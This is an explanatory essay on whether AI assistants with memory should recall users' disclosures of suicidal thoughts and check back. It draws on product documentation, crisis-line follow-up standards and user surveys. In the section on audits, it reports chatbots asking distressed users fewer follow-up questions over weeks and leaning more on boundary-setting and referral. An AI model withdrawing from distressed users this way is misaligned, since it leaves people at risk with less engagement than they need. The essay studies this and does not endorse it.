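# Should AI assistants remember users at risk and follow up with them?

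## How assistants remember, how they can make contact, and who is at risk

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. People use them for recipes, computer code and cover letters, and some also tell them about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse or an eating disorder. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Remembering Is Not Enough* that many users begin with everyday questions and disclose sensitive things only after trust has built up.

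When a user makes such a disclosure, it is fairly settled that the assistant should take the person seriously, respond with care and point to people who can help, such as a crisis helpline (988 in the United States). In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reports training ChatGPT along these lines. What should happen afterwards is much less settled. Until a few years ago the question hardly came up, because assistants started every conversation without any information from earlier ones. Now the main assistants have persistent memory, which means they can keep information about a user from one conversation and use it in later ones. So somebody has to decide whether the assistant should remember such a disclosure, whether it should bring it up again or even message the user first, and whether anyone else should be told.

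In a hypothetical case, Ana tells an assistant on a Tuesday night that she is thinking of ending her life. The assistant gives her a helpline number, and she accepts it and closes the app. On Friday, she might open the app again and ask for help with a job application. She might also not come back at all, and the company would not know whether she had called the helpline, talked to a friend or felt better the next morning.

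### From one conversation to the next

A language model, the part of the assistant that writes the replies, stores nothing between replies. Each time Ana presses send, the software sends the model the text of the conversation so far, and the model continues it. The assistant can therefore refer on Tuesday night to something she typed ten minutes earlier, but a new chat starts without that text.

Memory is added to this arrangement without changing the model itself. The company's software saves text about the user and later gives it to the model along with the user's latest message. Outsiders have reverse-engineered much of how the commercial systems do this, and Min and colleagues built a test system from those accounts and from technical reports on open models. This evidence suggests that the commercial systems keep a lasting store of facts about the user, such as "works in a shop, wants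 an office job", and a short list of dated summaries of recent chats, such as "Tuesday: said she was thinking of ending her life, took a helpline number". They also appear to give the model tools to add or delete entries.

When OpenAI launched memory in April 2024, ChatGPT saved entries only during a chat and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, since April 2025 a background process has also gone through users' past chats and built a picture of each user without being asked. The 2026 version updates that picture as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Anthropic's Claude instead saves entries by topic during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

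An entry about Ana is harder to keep current than one about a tourist. "Is thinking of ending her life" may be true on Tuesday and false by Friday, and the assistant can't tell from a calendar when it stopped being true.

The last step is choosing which stored information to give the model. The test system that Min and colleagues built has room for 6,144 tokens of memory, or several thousand words (a token is a word or part of one). Before each turn, the software fills that space in a fixed order: a core profile, then summaries of recent sessions, then notes by topic, with recent and relevant material ranked first. Entries have dates so that the model can work out how much time has passed, and a label marks the retrieved text as background so that the model does not mistake it for a new message. ChatGPT, by contrast, searches a user's history only when past context is likely to improve the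 answer, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

When Ana asks about a job application on Friday, software that selects by relevance will probably leave out Tuesday's conversation, because it has little to do with a cover letter. Software that inserts the latest summaries whatever the question is, as commercial assistants apparently do, will include Tuesday's summary in the model's input along with the job advert. Two assistants that both "have memory" could therefore treat her quite differently because of a general rule about useful context, even if nobody made a decision about suicide risk.

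Deletion is easy to get wrong because ChatGPT stores a saved memory separately from the chat it came from. Deleting one can leave the other in place, so Ana has to remove both Tuesday's chat and the memory, along with any file or connected app that holds the same information. OpenAI may then keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces later references to a subject but doesn't delete the source. Claude's memory entries also remain after the original chat is deleted, until the user deletes them or resets the whole memory.

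Gemini draws on stored chats, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using it for personalisation. Deleting a chat does not remove it if human reviewers have already examined it. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years.

### What the main assistants keep by default

Someone in Ana's state on a Tuesday night is unlikely to check her privacy settings, so the defaults matter a good deal. The table lists the defaults from the companies' help pages as of late 2026, though Meta's page has no calendar date and may be older. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify whether memory starts on or off. Popular Science reports that it starts on, and BGR reported in 2025 that the European Union was the exception.

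| Assistant | Is memory on from the start? | What happens to health and other sensitive matters? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, though not in the EU as of 2025 | They can enter memory if the user shares them |
| Claude | Yes, on plans for individuals | Memory leaves them out unless the user opts in |
| Gemini | Yes, but Google is changing how it stores chats | Memory may use them to personalise answers |
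| Meta AI | Yes, it can save relevant details by itself | Some topics need an explicit request; "unsafe" details stay out |

Anthropic's examples of sensitive topics include health, religious beliefs and politics. Suicidal thoughts are not listed but would presumably count as health, so on default settings Claude's memory should hold nothing about Ana's chat on Tuesday. If she had opted in, she would see a notice each time Claude saved something sensitive. The chat still stays in her history, and on a paid plan Claude can search old chats, but only when the user asks about them.

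It is harder to predict what Meta AI would do. Meta does not list the topics that need an explicit request or explain what makes a detail unsafe, and a disclosure of suicidal thoughts could plausibly fall under either. Once Meta AI saves a detail, it can use it across all the accounts a person has linked in Meta's Accounts Center. According to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025), these memories come only from one-to-one conversations, not group chats.

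Gemini's default settings are changing. Google describes memory as on by default in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. A Google help page listed Keep Activity, the setting that stores chats, as on by default for adults too, with stored chats deleted automatically after 18 months unless the user picks another period. On 17 November 2026, McNeal (2026) reported in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* that Google was separating chat history from permission to train on chats, with both off by default. The change was due to reach users over the following weeks. Gemini's memory works from stored chats, so it would have very little to remember about a user who starts with history off.

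A week earlier, Google began offering a page where users can read, correct and delete what Gemini has gathered about them. The page is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge (2026) found it working on a free account elsewhere (*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*).

A company can store a chat that its assistant cannot recall in later conversations. With history off, Google has until now kept chats for 72 hours, and McNeal reports that the new period is about two months. For most of that time, Google would have the text of Ana's disclosure, but Gemini could not use it in a new conversation.

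An assistant can also have a safety memory without remembering anything else about the user. A safety memory is a short, temporary note that a company keeps only because it bears on a serious risk, unlike a profile of someone's tastes and projects. OpenAI's safety summaries are the leading example. Turning off Memory in ChatGPT stops personalisation, but according to OpenAI's help page, context may still be used in limited ways for safety and security in "rare, high-risk situations". The safety exception also covers temporary chats, which otherwise don't create or update memories.

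### Three ways to come back to it

People talk about an assistant "following up" as if this were one thing. It covers three acts, and they need different machinery.

In a follow-up on return, the assistant raises the earlier disclosure when the user next opens a conversation. When Ana asks about the job application, the assistant helps but also asks how she has been since Tuesday. This needs a dated one-line note that lasts until she comes back, and a safety memory would be enough. It needs no new channel, because Ana opens the app herself. Ordinary memory lacks a rule for mentioning something unrelated to the request. Such a rule is technically possible, since ChatGPT's memory summary lets users specify which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when, but the user has to write it.

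Follow-up on return can't reach Ana on the other Friday, when she stays away. That requires outreach, where the assistant, or the company running it, sends the first message. The software then needs a process that runs while nobody is typing, a time to act, and a route to Ana's phone or inbox, such as a notification or an email. Besides the disclosure, it has to remember how she agreed to be contacted, what it has already sent, and whether she answered. Otherwise it might keep writing to someone who has asked it to stop.

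Much of this already exists. Google's privacy notice covers scheduled actions and tasks in Gemini, and lists notification permission among the phone settings users can manage. ChatGPT's memory process works in the background. Some companies also send messages to bring users back, for commercial reasons. But a scheduled task currently depends on a user's instruction. Ana would have had to ask on Tuesday for a message on Friday, which is a lot to expect of someone who has just taken a helpline number and closed the app.

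A third-party alert warns someone other than the user, such as a relative, that the user may be at risk. It is the most drastic of the three acts, yet it needs the least memory of past conversations, since it could go out on Tuesday night with the chat still open. It does need another person's name and contact details and, if it is to rest on consent, a record that Ana agreed to it beforehand. OpenAI's Trusted Contact is an attempt at such an alert.

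Gemini's phone apps can already call and message a user's contacts on request. But the ability to send a message does not make an assistant reliable in an emergency. Google advises against using Gemini's screen automation, which operates Android apps on the user's behalf, for emergencies or sensitive tasks.

So an assistant may have a detailed, lasting memory but no way to contact anyone, while another could alert Ana's sister even if it forgets every chat. Objecting to one of these acts doesn't necessarily mean objecting to the others.

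### Who counts as at risk, and how many there are

A user at risk is a person whose words suggest a real chance of serious harm. The main concerns are suicide and self-harm, but the term also covers abuse, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. The definition is based on the user's words because a company running an assistant often has little other evidence.

The most useful public count comes from OpenAI, which estimated on 27 October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have chats containing "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a press figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. Multiplying the two gives about 1.2 million people a week.

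The words "explicit" and "planning or intent" make OpenAI's category narrow. Suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, ranges from passing wishes to a definite plan, and the 0.15% leaves out users who only hint at it or whose thoughts stop short of planning or intent. Ana said she was thinking of ending her life, but whether she would be counted depends on what else she typed. But the word "potential" makes the category looser than a clinician's finding, because OpenAI counted signs in text and did not assess anyone.

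OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, a broader category that would include Ana's message. This percentage is smaller than the first because it is a share of all messages, and someone who talks about suicide one evening may send dozens of messages about other things in the same week.

The estimate for psychosis or mania was 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people by the same calculation. Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared in 0.15% of weekly users. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI gave no figures for abuse or eating disorders.

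All of these figures are rough, and I'd trust little beyond their order of magnitude. OpenAI called them initial estimates and warned that because the events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. It also accepts some false positives in its detection system to catch more real cases, so a flag does not establish that a person is in danger.

Evidence from another assistant suggests that the phenomenon is not limited to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai with a tool designed to protect users' privacy, and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. That rate, roughly 0.33%, is about twice OpenAI's headline figure, but the two are not directly comparable because severe vulnerability is a broader category than suicidal planning, and the Claude figure is a share of conversations while OpenAI's is a share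 of people.

OpenAI's estimate doesn't include how many of the people who make such a disclosure open the app again within a few days. If nearly all of them do, following up when they return could reach almost everyone whom outreach could. If many stay away, it would miss them. Some of them may be the people in most danger, and others may feel better and have no further use for a chatbot.

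## The case for remembering and checking back

Crisis lines have long offered to ring suicidal callers back a day or two after the first call. Their reasons carry over fairly directly to AI assistants, and they make up the case for having the assistant remember what Ana said on Tuesday and ask about it later:

1. The danger often lasts longer than the conversation in which someone discloses it.
2. People in danger often do not ask for help a second time.
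3. Whoever has heard a disclosure like this, and can do something useful at little cost, has a reason to do it.
4. An assistant with persistent memory has heard the disclosure and can check back at little cost.

If all of that is true, the company running the assistant has a reason to build it to check back. The claim about having a reason to act is a moral one. The rest are empirical, so evidence could show that they are wrong. Whether "useful" is the right word depends on whether renewed contact does people any good, which is another empirical question that a later section covers. A reason is also weaker than an obligation, so someone could accept the whole list and still think that privacy matters more.

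### Whether the danger lasts and people ask again

In Crisis Now's *The Vital Role of 988 Lifeline's Follow-up Contacts*, Megan Stone, a manager at the 988 Lifeline (the US national crisis line), explains that the situations behind a crisis usually haven't gone away by the next day. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 adults who had called the line while suicidal, on average 13 days after the call. Nearly all said the call had helped, but 40.8% had thought about killing themselves since. Among those who had felt extremely likely to act on their thoughts when they called, the share was 51.6%.

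The study probably misses some of the callers in the most danger, because counsellors did not invite those who needed emergency services. But most of the people interviewed had not had suicidal thoughts again, so a check-in would often reach someone who was doing better.

A Chinese study, *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, tracked young people for longer. A hotline had rated 2,000 callers as high risk, and over the next year the researchers reached 1,656 of them at least once. Of those, 278, or about one in six, had carried out a suicidal act. The callers they never reached were more likely to have reported high suicidal intent at the start, so the share among all 2,000 may be higher.

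All of these people had called a crisis line. The figures don't show whether people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are in less danger on average, or whether they include people who would never call anyone.

There is less evidence that people don't ask for help a second time. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes interviews with 654 callers whom US counsellors had referred to health care. About two weeks later, 41.9% had used the referral. Of the suicidal callers, 151 had not, though a quarter of those had found comparable help elsewhere. Callers at higher risk were no more likely to go than the others. Among insured callers, 59.6% used a mental health referral, against 35.6% of the uninsured. So part of the problem is money, which a follow-up message wouldn't solve.

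The reviewers rated that study as having a high risk of bias, and failing to take up a referral isn't quite the same as failing to ask again. Some people who go quiet have recovered. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that Ana's silence on Friday doesn't show she is safe.

*Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* (Zhamaliyeva, Baspakova et al., 2026) reports that screening patients for suicide risk does not reduce attempts unless treatment or support follows. An assistant that detects risk, gives a crisis line number and never returns to the subject has done something much like screening without follow-up.

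### Continuity of care

Health researchers use "continuity of care" to mean that information, plans or relationships carry over from one contact to the next. Engström, André and colleagues (2025) describe the usual three kinds in *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*. Informational continuity means that whoever is treating you has access to information about your earlier care and circumstances. Management continuity means that care arrives on time and follows guidelines. Relational continuity means that you have an ongoing relationship with a doctor who gets to know you as a person.

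An assistant with memory could provide informational continuity by remembering what Ana has typed, although it wouldn't have her doctor's notes. It could provide a little management continuity by asking on Friday whether she rang the helpline, or by reminding her of a plan she had made for bad nights. It couldn't arrange or change her treatment unless a health service gave it a way to do so.

It is more doubtful that an assistant could provide relational continuity. It could build up knowledge of Ana much as a family doctor does. But Engström and colleagues suggest that continuity might also help because the patient comes to trust the doctor more, and the doctor comes to feel more empathy and responsibility for the patient. It is far from obvious that software can replace those.

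This matters because the impressive evidence is about relationships with doctors. Engström and colleagues found four studies of mortality, covering 5.6 million patients, and concluded that seeing the same general practitioner (GP) more consistently probably reduces premature deaths by 10–15%. In a Norwegian study, patients who had been with their GP for two or three years had 8% lower odds of dying than those in their first year, and patients who had been with their GP for more than 15 years had 25% lower odds.

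All of this research is observational, so it can't establish cause and effect. Healthier people may find it easier to keep the same doctor, and a practice where patients see the same doctor may also be better staffed. The researchers adjusted for illness and social background, and eight of the 18 studies in the review measured continuity before the period in which they counted outcomes, which makes it less likely that poor health was disrupting continuity. The figures also cover deaths from all causes, not suicide specifically.

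Attempts to create continuity by rule have a poor record too. *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality* describes a scheme that gave patients aged 75 and over a named GP in 139 UK practices. After two years, patients were not seeing the same doctor more consistently, and emergency admissions had not fallen. Because the scheme didn't increase continuity, its failure doesn't show that continuity is useless. But it suggests that storing a note about Ana may not give her what a long relationship with a doctor might.

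### What crisis lines do after the call

Crisis lines are a closer precedent, because their counsellors also begin with a stranger and one conversation. Since February 2023, the 988 Lifeline has required its centres to offer follow-up to everyone who confirms having suicidal thoughts at the time or in the previous 24 hours. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) extend this requirement to people with thoughts of killing someone else. Centres must offer two follow-up conversations, the first 24 to 72 hours after the original contact.

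The counsellor asks for consent before the first conversation ends. 988 Lifeline's *Crisis Center Guidance* (2023) suggests telling the caller that the counsellor is concerned and asking, "Is it OK if we call you back to see how you are doing?" The caller can say no, and nobody has to give a name or other identifying details to get help.

If the caller says yes, the sample consent form records their number, the best times to ring and their preferred language. It also records whether the counsellor may leave a voicemail or a message with anyone else who answers, and whether each message may include more than a name and number. Someone living with an abusive partner, for example, could have good reason to want no message. The guidance also recommends telling callers that a different counsellor may ring and what that counsellor will be able to see.

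On the follow-up call, the counsellor asks how the person is and assesses the risk of suicide again. The two of them go over the safety plan, a short list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Ideally, they wrote it together during the first call. If the person felt suicidal but didn't use the plan, the counsellor asks what got in the way. The counsellor also offers to coordinate with anyone else providing care and to help the person reach other services. If nobody answers at the agreed time, the centre tries at least three times, including once on a different day.

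Follow-up is temporary, and counsellors are supposed to tell people when it will end. 988 Lifeline tells centres to explain that the calls don't replace treatment. It also advises against routinely offering follow-up to people who contact a centre often, because that would turn a short-term service into a permanent one. A bereavement or a change in someone's safety can justify an exception. An assistant would often face this problem with users who mention suicidal thoughts night after night.

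Most follow-up happens by phone. 988 Lifeline's documents are not quite consistent about email. The 2023 guidance advises against it, partly for privacy and partly because a counsellor can't assess someone properly that way, but *Crisis Center Follow-Up to Save Lives and Resources* (2015) counts letters, emails and texts as follow-up.

Follow-up was common well before it became compulsory. Draper's *988’s Vital Missing Piece* reports that 91% of centres provided it in 2015, and that nearly three-quarters of those had no dedicated funding for it. Yet in a 2024 survey, 31 states reported that nearly 22% of callers received follow-up. That figure includes callers who were never suicidal, so it doesn't measure how many eligible people the centres missed. Draper writes for a company that sells follow-up software and so has an interest in the subject, but one of Draper's points also applies to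 AI companies. Crisis centres learn whether their help worked mostly through follow-up. Without it, they know how fast they answered the phone but little about what happened to the caller afterwards.

Staffing limits how much more the centres can do. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Holliday and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71% of the centre leaders surveyed said their centre was understaffed. GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, gives a total of about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats routed to centres between July 2022 and September 2025, or roughly 113,000 a week. OpenAI's estimate implies that about ten times as many people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT. The comparison is crude, since ChatGPT has users all over the world and many people contact 988 about other things, but human counsellors clearly couldn't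 ring all these ChatGPT users with anything like the present workforce.

Software could send that many messages for very little money. This is the best support for the claim that an assistant can check back at little cost, at least to the company. But Ana might find the message intrusive, or somebody else might read it.

### Whether only a clinician would have a duty

One objection is that an assistant isn't Ana's doctor or therapist. Clinicians owe their patients follow-up because they have taken them on and are trained to do it well. A company that sells a writing and coding tool hasn't taken on its users as patients and doesn't have that training.

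Defenders of checking back can agree that the assistant has no clinical duties, and still want something closer to what people expect from a colleague. If Ana had told a colleague on Tuesday that she was thinking of ending her life, and on Friday the colleague talked to her only about her job application, most people would think something had gone wrong. The colleague has no licence and no duty to treat her, but knows something that perhaps nobody else does. Asking how she is would take a few seconds.

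Crisis lines don't reserve follow-up for clinicians either. The 988 Lifeline requires no particular degree or licence, and some centres use volunteers. But it does require training in crisis work, and a volunteer who needs help can turn to a supervisor. The comparison supports the idea that a non-clinician can check on someone, but it also suggests that a company should test and supervise an assistant before letting it follow up with users.

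A harder version of the objection is that nobody heard Ana. She typed into a program, and probably no employee read what she wrote. A person who has heard nothing can't be blamed for failing to ask. But the company designed the system that received her words, and it knows that some users will make disclosures like hers. It also chose to give the assistant a memory. If the assistant can bring up her holiday plans a week later but never what she disclosed, that results from the company's design.

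The objection does limit what the assistant should attempt. A colleague can ask how Ana is and offer to stay with her while she makes a call, but both the colleague and the assistant would be overstepping if they started treating her.

### How models behave when nobody designs for this

Two audits suggest that language models can drift in the opposite direction. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the test, 43 US mental health professionals and trainees played fictional clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression or an earlier suicide attempt, with one in each message. The participants put each message in their own words and then checked the model's reply for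 five things clinicians look for, including whether it invited the person to keep talking about the problem.

Only 14% of the 829 replies invited the client to say more, and these invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. The estimated chance of an invitation after a disclosure of past self-harm was 0.8% when the disclosure came seventh, about a sixth of the chance when it came first. Nearly all the replies did express empathy and encourage the client to seek support from somebody else, and later replies were more likely to name the risk openly.

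Judd and colleagues tested a single model, which is well behind the main assistants of late 2026, and used five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors. Every message added a risk factor, so the test can't separate the effect of growing risk from the effect of a longer chat. The test does show that a model can behave this way, which is a good reason to check the others.

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied real users over a longer period. Their data included 110 people who talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that was built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had memory of earlier sessions. The researchers sorted the users' messages by type of vulnerability and the chatbot's replies by type of response, then estimated how likely each response was in each situation.

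When users expressed inner distress, the chatbot became less likely to ask a follow-up question, by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points between the first week and the fourth. When an outside event had caused the distress, the likelihood fell by 6.5 points a week. For inner distress, replies that set a boundary, referred the user elsewhere or pushed back increased by nearly 4 points a week, mostly through boundary-setting and referral.

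A "follow-up question" here means any question that draws the user out during a chat, so the audit didn't measure whether the chatbot returned to an earlier disclosure. The decline might also be partly harmless. A chatbot that remembers three earlier sessions may need to ask less, and Chu and colleagues can't say why it happened, although they found no measurable change in the mix of distress that users expressed. Still, the chatbot had memory and asked fewer questions anyway, so a company that wants its assistant to check on people can't assume that memory will produce this by itself. (A Georgia Tech simulation, discussed later, tests what memory does to the quality of the help.)

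The same audit found that Replika, a companion chatbot, mostly answered distress with questions. The Replika data came from chats that users donated, without weekly tracking, so they don't show whether this pattern lasts. But they do suggest that not all chatbots withdraw. Chu and colleagues want developers to make sustained follow-up with vulnerable users an explicit aim of training.

### What this would mean on Ana's two Fridays

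On this view, the assistant should follow up when Ana comes back on Friday about the job application, though a sentence or two is enough. If she says she's fine or doesn't want to talk about it, the assistant should accept that and get on with the cover letter. If she is still thinking about suicide, it can follow the crisis lines' example and ask how she is now, whether she rang the helpline, what got in the way if she didn't, and who could be with her or see her soon.

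Friday is within the 72 hours that crisis lines allow for a first follow-up. The company should probably keep the note about Tuesday for longer than that, because the callers in the study by Gould and colleagues reported renewed suicidal thoughts about two weeks later. For this purpose, it doesn't need to keep the note for years or use it for anything else.

On this view, the assistant should reach out on the other Friday, when Ana stays away. If the company follows the crisis lines' example, the assistant has to ask on Tuesday night, before she closes the app, whether it may message her in a few days. It should also ask how to reach her and whether the message may mention what they talked about, since a notification on a locked phone is at least as public as a voicemail. Only if she agrees does it send a short message on Friday, and perhaps one or two more if she doesn't reply, and then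 it stops.

If Ana agrees to a follow-up and then never answers, the assistant still doesn't know whether she is in danger. But the argument for checking back doesn't justify telling somebody else, such as her sister. That argument depends on the act doing little harm, and telling her sister could harm Ana a great deal if that is the person she least wants to find out.

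## The case for keeping little and waiting to be asked

Some crisis lines, unlike the 988 Lifeline, follow an older tradition in which callers decide what to disclose, whether to ring again and whether anyone else should know. An AI assistant that followed this tradition would help Ana as well as it could on Tuesday night, keep as little record of the conversation as possible, and return to the subject only if she did.

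Four separate arguments support keeping little and waiting to be asked. People may not disclose anything to an assistant that remembers. Memory can also carry information out of the setting in which they shared it. A company that profits from use has a financial motive for contacting users, as well as the good motive of helping them. Finally, a check-in implies further support, which the product may not provide.

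### Helplines that leave it to the caller

Chad Varah, an English priest, started the charity Samaritans in 1953. Its volunteers listen and leave decisions to the caller, an approach the charity calls befriending. Centres in about 40 countries now share this approach through the Befrienders Worldwide network. The network's *Guiding policies and practices* (2023) tells members that callers remain responsible for their own lives and keep the right to make decisions, even a decision to die.

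The New York branch of Samaritans is strict about leaving decisions to the caller. According to Samaritans NYC's *24-hour crisis hotline*, the branch doesn't use caller ID or trace calls, and it won't send the police or an ambulance without the caller's consent. Its volunteers still ask every caller directly about suicidal thoughts, whatever the reason for the call.

The main US network, now called 988, takes a different view. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, as it was then known, based its *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016) on "active engagement" and "active rescue". Counsellors try to work with the caller first, but may have to send help without consent. According to *Moral Dilemmas in Helpline Rescue Policies* (Mishara and Weisstub, 2024), US helplines must intervene during a suicide attempt even against the caller's will, while Samaritans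 respects the caller's right to decide.

In the early 2010s, Samaritans volunteers in Britain generally did not step in against the wishes of a caller who said they intended to die. Today, Samaritans may contact an ambulance service, the police or social services if an adult can't make decisions about their own safety, for example because they don't understand the risks or lose consciousness during the call. It may do the same for any child. Nightline Association's *Suicide calls*, guidance for student listening services, reports that every established UK helpline it consulted, including Samaritans, will sometimes call emergency services against the caller's wishes. Samaritans' main test is still whether the person can make their own decisions, rather than how much danger they are in.

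Samaritans also keeps more information than its reputation for anonymity might suggest. Volunteers can't see a caller's number or email address, but Samaritans stores both centrally, and authorised staff can reveal them through a documented process, for example to respond to a police request. It doesn't record phone calls, and it deletes emails and online chats 30 days after the last contact.

Samaritans also sometimes offers to ring people back or agrees a support plan with them, and shares the details internally so that the next volunteer knows the situation. Samaritans' *Website Privacy Statement for Affiliate Branches*, an earlier document, explains that this can help people who find it difficult to go over previous conversations. Befrienders Worldwide wants its members to offer follow-up to anyone at risk of suicide.

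Samaritans, the best-known caller-led service, does remember people and contact them again, mostly by agreement. It also sometimes calls people whom the police or someone else has referred. If a caller shares no contact details, Samaritans says it can't get in touch, except by replying to an email. But an AI company usually has Ana's account details already, so it would have to choose not to use them.

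### Why people tell a machine

Many people never tell anyone about their suicidal thoughts. In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), the social worker Stacey Freedenthal cites a study in which only 45% of people who died by suicide had let others know, even indirectly, that they were thinking of it. If some people talk to a chatbot because nothing happens afterwards, memory and follow-up could silence the people they are meant to protect. The company might never notice, because those people would not mention suicide in their chats.

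One reader told Freedenthal that ChatGPT had saved her life after her partner's suicide, partly because she could say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police. Another liked that it "leaves no trace and generates no paperwork". ChatGPT does store chats, but the belief that it doesn't may have helped make the conversation possible.

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, offer more systematic evidence. They analysed Reddit posts about AI and distress, turned the themes into a questionnaire, and surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The survey asked why they had turned to AI rather than a person, and they could choose several reasons:

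| Reason | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Not wanting to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Worry about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Professional help cost too much | 30.7% |
| Professional help wasn't available soon enough | 29.2% |
| The problem didn't seem serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Fear of what might happen after telling a professional | 21.3% |

Most of these people were receiving care, with 71.3% in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. Fewer than half (40.1%) said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Some had specific fears about professionals. One participant worried that nobody would look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's, if a hospital admitted her. The questionnaire contained more items about relationships than about access to care, which may have skewed the results.

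*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a smaller survey, found similar reasons among 53 people who described turning to AI during a mental health crisis. A third had feared judgement from other people, and 26% had not wanted to be a burden. One was in distress about being LGBTQ+ and had not come out to family or friends. None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline afterwards, although some chatbots had repeatedly told them to. But only four had been actively suicidal at the time, so the survey is weak evidence about people in Ana's position.

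These reasons apply differently to memory, follow-up questions and alerts. If Ana didn't want to worry anyone, the assistant could keep a note or ask her a question on Friday without worrying anyone, but a message to her sister would cause the worry she was trying to avoid. Fear of what a professional might do also counts mainly against alerts, unless users suspect that a stored note could reach other people. Fear of judgement is more of a problem for memory, because being asked about Tuesday again might make Ana feel that the assistant now treats her as a suicidal person.

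Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. They used the rankings to calculate a score, which is positive when a person prefers crisis resources or a handoff to a human over more conversation with the AI. The score averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk.

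The people at highest risk were the least keen on being referred to other help, but on average they were close to neutral. The whole sample was divided on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. The situation was hypothetical, and the score combines showing a helpline number with connecting someone to a person, so it doesn't directly measure what people think of alerting a relative.

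There is also some evidence that people hide things from software. Yoo, Rodriguez and Shi (2025), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, interviewed 17 people with experience of depression while they tried a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers left out crisis scenarios, but participants described their habits elsewhere. One used a private browsing window for sensitive searches because earlier ones had triggered "super annoying" pop-ups asking "Do you need help?" Others cleared their history, or asked for "depression coping skills" instead of saying they were depressed. Someone who words a request that way gets less useful help at the time and leaves the assistant with little to follow up.

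The best reply to this case is that forgetting also puts people off. Participants in the same interviews wanted advice suited to them, and some wanted the chatbot to ask more about their situation first. One person in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues said ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it, and that this made them feel worse. Freedenthal retells the account of a woman who credits ChatGPT with keeping her alive. Its reply drew on what she had told it in earlier conversations.

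Neither survey compared people whose chatbot had memory with people whose chatbot had none, so it isn't clear which effect is larger. Trans Lifeline's *Crisis Callers' Bill of Rights* demands that hotlines tell callers in advance when they use the police or location tracking, and a company could at least be as open about its assistant's notes and alerts. But if the assistant tells Ana on Tuesday night that it will keep a note, she may stop typing, and if the company explains this only in the settings, she will probably never read it.

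### Information given for one night

Suppose Ana would have told the assistant anyway. She might still object to what happens to the information later, even if no outsider ever sees it.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, explains why. On this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it, not that it stays secret or that the person has complete control over it. Each movement has five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence. If a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem and the doctor tells the patient's employer, the doctor violates the patient's privacy because the recipient and the terms have both changed. This is true even if the patient never asked the doctor to keep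 quiet.

On Tuesday, Ana tells the assistant that she is thinking of ending her life. She is both the sender and the subject of this information, and the recipients are the assistant and the company behind it. She would probably say she shared it to get through the night.

Even if the company stores Tuesday's summary securely and passes it to no one, the summary can still cause problems when she asks for help with a job application on Friday. If the assistant uses it to steer her towards less demanding jobs, something she disclosed in a crisis has begun to affect her working life, and she may never find out why it gave that advice. Or she may be sharing her screen with a careers adviser when the assistant asks how she has been since Tuesday, in which case the adviser receives some of that information too.

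Defenders of checking back can accept all of this and still defend asking Ana on Friday how she is. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new use of information can be legitimate if it serves the purposes of the original setting well enough, and the purpose of Tuesday's conversation was to help keep Ana safe. Asking how she is arguably continues that conversation, while adjusting her career advice doesn't. So the theory counts heavily against putting her disclosure into a general profile, but much less against a safety memory that the assistant uses only to check on her.

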